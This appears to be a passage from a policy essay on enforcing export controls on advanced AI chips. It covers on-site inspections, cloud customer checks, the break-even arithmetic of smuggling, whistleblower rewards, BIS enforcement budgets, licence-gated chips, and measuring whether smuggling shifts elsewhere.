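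Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections highly despite the Super Micro case, in which one defendant allegedly pretended to be an assistant from a local law firm. They recommend checking the identity of everyone present, looking for signs that someone has moved the labels, and testing whether the servers work, which would immediately expose a dummy server.

### Who is using a rented chip

A chip in a Malaysian data centre may pass every location check while a forbidden customer uses it remotely from China. Know-your-customer checks can close this gap if the cloud provider traces each customer's owners in company registers and compares the stated purpose with the customer's business. For example, a small furniture importer that wants 700 H100s should have to explain what it needs them for.

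These checks screen customers before they start but do not show what they do afterward. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that auditors compare the computing power a provider supplied with what the customer declared. A provider can measure this without reading the customer's data, so it is less intrusive than monitoring the work itself. But it also reveals less, because the same amount of computing power can train a weapons model or a shopping assistant.

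Customers could still split a large order between providers. If the providers reported large approved rentals to BIS, rather than reporting only refusals as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group do, officials could add up what one owner rents from all of them. The owner could then hide the total only by using a false identity for each account.

Customer checks need not be a large burden if small customers are exempt. In the DNA trade, a human check costs about $14 per customer. A cloud check might cost a hundred times as much, or about $1,400, but that is small compared with the value of 700 H100s, which is about $12.6 million at the prices in the Super Micro case.

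CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* argues that customer checks should also be stricter when a server leaves the factory. American law bans some exports but does not stop Chinese companies from buying the same equipment inside the United States. This matters because China lets dealers sell smuggled chips openly, so American officials get little help once the goods arrive.

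### The smuggler's sum

Suppose a smuggler buys a server for $250,000 and resells it at a 50% premium, for a profit of $125,000. If the authorities seize the server first, the smuggler loses $250,000. With a chance *p* of being caught, smuggling stops paying when

(1 − *p*) × 125,000 = *p* × 250,000, which gives *p* = 1/3.

Adding a $500,000 fine raises the loss from being caught to $750,000 and lowers the break-even chance of being caught to about 14%. Resale premiums vary, so the next table shows the same calculation for other premiums.

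| Resale premium | Break-even chance if the smuggler loses only the server | With an added fine of $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 22% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% | 14% |
| 100% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI guesses that about 25% of chip smuggling has been exposed. That is above the 14% at which smuggling breaks even in the example, yet the trade kept growing. One reason is that exposed smugglers often go unpunished. Many of the known cases come from journalists, and the Super Micro charges came about two and a half years after the alleged scheme began. A smuggler who has already sold the server keeps the profit and risks only the fine, so the break-even chance of being caught rises from 14% to 25%. If a court also confiscates the $375,000 from the sale, the break-even chance falls back to 14%.

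Smugglers also charge a higher premium when the risk rises. If they face a 25% chance of being caught and fined, they need a 100% premium to break even, and buyers who badly want the chips may pay it. Enforcement then acts as a tax, so the same money buys fewer chips. This calculation leaves out prison, which probably deters an executive in California more than a dealer in Shenzhen.

### Paying insiders to report

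Large-scale smuggling involves many people, any of whom could report it. The Singapore server case began with an anonymous tip. CNAS recommends a reward programme like the one run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. A bipartisan Senate bill from April 2025 would create such a programme for export violations. CNAS also recommends letting private individuals sue violators and keep part of the penalty.

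With a $500,000 fine per server, the reward would be between $50,000 and $150,000. At $150,000, one informer would earn more than the whole gang's profit of $125,000. Rewards also make large gangs more likely to be exposed than small ones. If each member has a 10% chance of reporting the others in a given year, a gang of five has a 41% chance of exposure and a gang of twenty has an 88% chance. Some smuggling would probably move to smaller groups, which would have trouble handling thousands of servers.

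The SEC has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2011, from which CNAS infers penalties of $7 billion to $22 billion. The regulator might have collected some of that without the tips. Export cases are harder, because a reward depends on collecting a fine, and a shell company can disappear before it pays. A worker in Malaysia or China also gets little protection from American law. The programme should therefore work best against server makers and cloud companies with money and staff in the United States or allied countries. Smaller guaranteed payments for tips that lead to a seizure might encourage other insiders to report, though any reward also attracts false accusations that officials have to investigate.

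### Paying for enforcement

These penalties deter no one unless somebody investigates. BIS had a total budget of $191 million in mid-2025, and the White House requested $313 million for the 2026 financial year, according to CNAS. The request for 2027 is $450 million, which Avellar and Grunewald still consider too little. CyberScoop puts federal spending on enforcing export controls at $122 million in 2025, about a twentieth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case.

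CNAS argues that a larger budget would probably pay for itself, because several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have brought penalties of more than $200 million. That is possible, but only if courts impose the fines and smugglers can pay them. Congress should therefore judge the budget by how much it raises smugglers' risk, not by the income from fines.

Private auditors could do some of the work, since BIS has few staff, but no system for accrediting them exists yet. If exporters choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors will have a reason to overlook problems, so BIS should assign them.

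### Inspection rights that survive a dispute

Iran suspended inspections after the attacks of June 2025 and still had its enriched uranium. An inspection right is stronger if the government or company that ends it immediately loses something valuable. Foster plans to propose a law that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, and each chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. An owner who shut out inspectors could then lose the use of the chips.

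The threat would be powerful, but it is close to the kill switch that foreign buyers fear. A government would hesitate to run its hospitals on chips that another country could turn off, so Huawei would gain customers. A milder version would make new chips, repairs and software updates conditional on inspections. This should work for a few years at a time, because AI chips quickly become outdated, but not against a country that can make its own chips.

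Restrictions should also make it hard for governments to trade away the inspections they demand. The United States relaxed its pressure on Pakistan's nuclear programme when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. CyberScoop warns against dropping smuggling prosecutions in return for trade concessions from China. If smugglers expect such a deal, the penalties will deter them less.

### Measure displacement from the start

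When the United States lifted its restriction on the H20 chip, Epoch AI could not tell what happened to smuggling, partly because nobody had measured it well beforehand. Officials can avoid this problem if, before a rule takes effect, they record a baseline and state which results would count as failure.

| What to record beforehand | Possible sign of displacement |
|---|---|
| Chip imports by countries outside the rule, such as India | Imports rise without new data centres to match |
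| Black-market prices for each chip model | Demand shifts to models that nobody can track |
| Sizes of cloud rentals | Many customers rent just under the limit |
| Share of exported chips that answer location checks | More chips go silent in one country or under one type of owner |

CNAS proposes that companies notify BIS whenever they export a controlled chip or transfer it to a new owner. These notices would supply much of this information. If the Chip Security Act passes in December 2026, officials could have up to a year to collect the information before the first mechanisms become mandatory.

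A comparison group would help too. Researchers learned much about the American limits on cold medicines because states introduced them at different times. Introducing chip tracking country by country would allow the same comparison, but smugglers could go through countries that don't yet have it. BIS could instead apply the rule everywhere and randomly vary how often it audits each buyer. If more chips go missing from rarely audited buyers, that would suggest frequent audits either deter smuggling or push it towards those buyers. Serial numbers from chips on sale in China could help distinguish the two.

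### Threats that stay hidden

Some threats will stay hidden under any of these designs. Nobody can recall or monitor an open-weight model that people run on their own computers. Tracking rules for new exports won't locate chips already smuggled into China. A trained biologist may not need to order DNA, and a government that makes its own chips has no foreign supplier to report it. As algorithms improve, dangerous AI training may also fit into buildings too small to attract attention.

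Preparation for these threats has to work without a warning or a known attacker. Software companies need to deliver security fixes to users within hours or days of publishing them. Hospitals need protective equipment in stock before an outbreak, and vaccine makers need factories they can switch to making a vaccine for a new disease. These measures also help against accidents and natural epidemics, so the money is not wasted if no hidden attacker exists.

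Nobody has a comparable defence against an uncontrolled superintelligence. If a secret project could build one, better software updates would not be enough. Governments would have to find the project while it still needed many chips.
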